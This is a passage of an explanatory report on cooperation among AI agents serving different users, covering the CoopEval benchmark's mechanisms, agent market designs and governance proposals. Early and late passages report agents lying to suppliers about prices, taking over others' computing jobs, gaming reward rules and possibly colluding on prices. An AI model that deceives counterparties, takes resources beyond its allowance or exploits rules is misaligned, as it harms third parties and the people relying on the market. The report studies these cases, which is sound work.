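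There is no clear trend yet across model generations in the gap between coordinators and teams of agents with different users. Paliskara and colleagues found a gap in all five models they tested, but they didn't compare several generations of one model. Anthropic's examples of identical behaviour don't compare older and newer models either. Developers seem to differ more consistently in how their agents treat other people's property. Claude agents rarely or never took over others' computing jobs, but the GPT and Qwen agents often did.

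Agents still deceive outsiders, and one family of models has started doing so. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs had previously used GPT models as its example of agents that score well without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. These lies served the agents' principals, at least in the short run, so the agents would pass a loyalty test that measured only profit. Opus 5.5 had learned not to fix prices with its rivals, but it still lied to its suppliers.

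## What can rules and institutions do that training cannot?

When Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's price, the lie worked because the supplier couldn't check it. A developer could try to train the next model to be more honest. The market's operator could instead let suppliers ask for a receipt, so that even a dishonest agent would gain nothing from this lie. The receipt rule is a cooperation mechanism, a change to the rules of an interaction that gives purely self-interested agents a reason to cooperate.

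### Four mechanisms

*CoopEval*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Under all four, players remain free to defect, and no money comes in from outside. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows how each one works.

*Repetition* means the same players meet again and remember what happened. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, and both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. A player that keeps cooperating expects a total of 2/(1 − δ). One that defects at once gets 3 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. With δ = 0.8, players expect five rounds, and cooperating earns 10 on average while defecting earns 7. If the players knew which round was the last, nothing would deter them from defecting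 in it, so nothing would deter them in the round before, and so on back to the first.

*Reputation* extends this to changing partners by giving each agent a record that later partners can see. The same arithmetic applies if all later partners respond to a defection. As in Vallinder and Hughes's giving game, others can fairly judge a refusal to cooperate only if they know who the agent's partner was.

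In *mediation*, players can let a third party, the mediator, choose for them. The mediator announces its plan in advance. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. The table shows A's payoff.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

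Delegating is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is better if B delegates too. A has to trust the mediator but doesn't have to trust B.

In a *contract*, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each player does. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, the outcome that gave the defector 3 and the cooperator 0 now gives the defector 1 and the cooperator 2.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
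|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperation is a dominant strategy for a completely selfish agent. Any payment above 1 has this effect. If both cooperate, neither pays anything.

CoopEval proves that selfish players can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium under each mechanism. For repetition and reputation, this requires that further rounds be likely enough. But the mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation, because there is also an equilibrium in which everybody defects throughout and rejects every contract.

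Talking isn't enough, because defecting still earns a player one unit more, whatever the players have promised. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a related experiment by Dante (2025), in which five language-model agents repeated a study by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who researched how communities manage shared resources. The agents achieved the best possible result when they could make agreements and punish anyone who broke them, but failed when they could only talk.

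### What six models did with the mechanisms

CoopEval tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. It told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma above
- a public goods game with three players and a pot that grows by half
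- the *traveler's dilemma*, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both do well by naming 5, but one can get 6 by naming 4, and this reasoning leads selfish players all the way down to 2.
- a *trust game*, in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

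For mediation and contracts, the agents also had to write the rules. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the last three rounds. In one version of reputation, an agent saw only its partner's games. A fuller version also showed the earlier games of that partner's partners.

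In the table, payoffs are scaled so that the average is 0 when everyone defects and 100 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after 1,000 steps of selection, in which models with higher payoffs gained a larger share of the population.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
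| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. With mechanisms, the same models cooperated far more under the same selfish instruction, which is more informative than their defection without them. The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs and by what the other players would rationally do, so they seem to have cooperated out of self-interest.

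Contracts worked best on average. Mediation came second, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". The agents usually wrote good contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and only 50–67% of most models' proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 83% of Claude's.

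Cooperation fell from 59 under repetition to 32 under reputation, where partners changed. Agents that had the fuller record did even worse, although in theory it should help by separating justified refusals from selfish ones. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer that had no record. In an extra test on the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler reputation system worked better when further rounds were less likely, whereas selfish agents that understood the incentives would have cooperated more when further rounds were more likely. These results matter for agents on the open internet, which often deal with strangers and may have little besides reputation to judge them by.

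The ranking of mechanisms depends on the game. In a stag hunt where each agent received 5 for successful cooperation, agents averaged 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. An agent in this game needs only some assurance that its partner will cooperate, and a record of the partner's past behavior can provide that. Negotiating a contract seems to have been an unnecessary complication for the weaker models.

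Selection raised cooperation to almost 100% under the three mechanisms where the researchers could simulate it. When Willis and colleagues simulated selection without such mechanisms, selfish agents took over large anonymous groups, so changing the rules can apparently reverse the effect of selection. But part of the increase in cooperation came from the decline of models that used the mechanisms badly. GPT-4o had the lowest payoff of the six models under mediation and contracts, and also without a mechanism, where it cooperated with defectors. The groups also had only two or three players, and the researchers' software carried out every contract perfectly.

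### The argument against relying on training

CoopEval gives two reasons to prefer mechanisms to prosocial training or prompting. First, training and prompting depend on well-meaning developers and users. A developer can decide not to train its agents to be prosocial, and a user can ask an agent to be selfish. Second, prosocial behaviour may not survive as developers make models more capable and optimise them for success. As evidence, the paper cites the free-riding of reasoning models and the drift of selfish learners to defection, both described earlier. Under a good mechanism, an agent that gets better at pursuing its user's interests should also get better at cooperating.

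The first reason is weaker if a few companies train most of the agents. One company's decision can then affect millions of agents, whereas each marketplace has to adopt its own rules. But training can't do much for other people if a single selfish instruction overrides it, as one did with some models' generosity in the collective risk game.

The second reason applies mainly to unconditional cooperators, which defectors can exploit. A developer can instead train an agent to withdraw from partners that defect, as Piche and colleagues did. This only works if the agent meets its partners again or can see their records, because otherwise it has no past behavior to respond to. Conditional cooperation therefore depends on repetition or reputation as well as training.

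### What the mechanisms require

Each approach works only under certain conditions.

| | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Partners that are likely to meet again and can recognise each other |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and accurate records |
| Mediation | A third party that the agents trust to decide for them |
| Contracts | Actions that somebody can verify, and a way to make agents pay |
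| Prosocial training | Developers who choose to do it, and a disposition that survives users' instructions and competition |

CoopEval provided everything its mechanisms needed. The anonymous assistants in the opening example, which share an online service but can't communicate, have none of it. Until someone builds the missing institutions, any restraint has to come from the assistants themselves or from limits the service imposes.

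Identity is the most basic requirement. An agent that can abandon its name and return under a new one loses nothing from a bad reputation. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also consider Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities to claim more than a fair share. They suggest giving agents permanent identifiers and digitally signed certificates, which could prove, for example, that an agent has completed earlier deals. For benefits meant for individual people, they suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, which a person could get through an iris scan or from other people the system already trusts. Both methods require people to trust whoever runs the checks.

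Enforcement is another problem, especially if agents have to punish one another. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated eight language-model agents splitting restaurant bills. Ordering an expensive meal is the selfish choice, because the others pay for part of it. Some agents punished this, and "moralists" also punished agents that failed to punish. Explicit punishment helped to establish a norm of ordering cheap meals. But each punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a selfish agent would leave it to others. The researchers used prompts to make agents willing to punish, so without an outside enforcer, the mechanism depended on the agents' dispositions.

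The people who write the rules also cannot foresee every situation. In the worked contract, "defect" is a single action that anyone can recognise. A real contract might limit an assistant to ten requests a minute, and the assistant could then make each request much larger. An assistant that gives weight to the other users has a reason not to look for such gaps. Tomašev and colleagues point out that even when a market has clear goals and rewards, agents may find ways to earn the rewards without doing what the rewards are meant to encourage.

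Finally, agents must be willing and able to use the mechanism. In the mediation table, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 when its partner delegates, because the mediator defects against it. Training an agent to choose the cooperative action could therefore leave its user worse off than training it to recognise a good mediator and delegate. Something similar may have happened with contracts. In CoopEval's public goods game, Claude earned only 0.85 on average, less than the 1 each player gets if nobody contributes, while Qwen earned 1.78. CoopEval reports that Claude was sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defected, though Claude's results varied widely across the three repetitions.

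### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to design markets for AI agents before such markets develop by accident. They call these markets "sandbox economies" and recommend limiting how far a crisis in one can spread to the human economy.

One proposal is to give each user the same amount of a special currency, which their agent can spend on shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed that a fair division should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

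In their example of two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation, one can give way in return for payment. Payment would also help with the appointment discussed earlier, which was worth 5 to A's user and 8 to B's. If A's agent has the slot and sells it for 6 units of currency, A's user gains 1 and B's user gains 2, assuming each unit is worth 1 to both. Neither agent has to care about the other's user. B's agent also has less reason to exaggerate its user's need, because it has to pay for the slot.

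Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair result, because some users have better agents. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 Anthropic employees. In simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and $38 when a weaker one did. The employees with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as employees with stronger agents did. People without an agent could do even worse, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that these people would need separate protection.

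Agents also trade too fast for people to check each deal, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity. A second automated system could freeze an account or a transaction while it collected evidence, and human experts would decide the most difficult or important cases. This oversight would need records that nobody can alter, so that investigators could trace what went wrong. The automated overseers would also be AI systems, so their reliability would depend partly on their training.

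A small market of this kind already exists. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute. Its developers have used it for tasks in mathematics, finance and hardware design. The system supports the idea that prices can coordinate agents, but coordinating agents that work on a common problem inside one research system is easier than coordinating agents that represent rival firms.

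### Who writes the rules?

A market's designer has a lot of power over the people whose agents trade in it. Baronchelli starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that an agreement binds a person if their representative made it with their authority. By this reasoning, an agent's deals bind its user. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they also settle on usual prices and standard terms, which no user authorised.

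In a study by Baronchelli and colleagues, agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent showed that preference on its own, so a developer could inspect each agent individually without finding it. Better training of individual agents wouldn't necessarily prevent this, and neither would a contract between two of them, because the preference develops across many interactions.

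Hobbes thought a single ruler was the cure for disorder. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents strictly, while nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers. Financial markets already work roughly like this, with exchanges setting trading rules, regulators investigating abuses and courts hearing disputes. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the power to put it right.

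Other proposals also divide authority. In AgentCity, agents with different owners can propose, debate and amend rules. The rules then run as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) summarises an argument by Virgilio Almeida and colleagues for spreading oversight across several centres of authority while keeping humans in control. These are mostly designs, and there is much less evidence that they would work than there is for contracts in small games.

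### Substitutes or complements?

Training and rules can partly replace each other. Suppose that an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of w, and that a lone defector has to pay the cooperator t. If B cooperates, A values cooperating at 2 + 2w and defecting at 3 − t + wt. A therefore cooperates if

t > (1 − 2w) / (1 − w)

The threshold is the same if B defects. A payment above 1 deters a selfish agent, and a payment above 0.5 deters an agent with w = 1/3. If the contract sets the payment at 2 but not all defectors are caught, the enforcer has to catch more than half of them to deter a selfish agent, but only more than a quarter to deter an agent with w = 1/3. Partial concern for others can therefore make up for weak enforcement, and strong enough enforcement can deter even agents with little concern for others.

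In other situations, both institutions and training are necessary. Someone had to appoint the advisory leads in the shared-budget task and the safety leads in the sepsis teams, but the agents also had to be inclined to follow good advice or protect patients.

Rules could also reward prosocial training. *Governing AI Economic Agency* proposes gates between agent markets and the human economy that open or close depending on an agent's properties. If a reliable test of prosocial behaviour existed, a market could admit only agents that passed it, which would give developers a commercial reason to train agents to be prosocial. *Governance by Design* (2026) combines both approaches, proposing courts where agents can appeal against unfair punishment and procedures for passing on values to new agents before they enter shared spaces. CoopEval leaves specially trained agents to future work, so its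 results don't show how much training would add to a good mechanism or how often it would interfere with it.

Neither approach automatically protects outsiders. A contract like the one above would work equally well for two shops that wanted to keep prices high, and CoopEval warns that its mechanisms could support such collusion. Courts can refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement, but a smart contract could make the payments without a court. Customers would then depend on a regulator detecting the agreement, or on agents refusing to sign it, as Opus 5.5 did when it repeatedly refused to join cartels.
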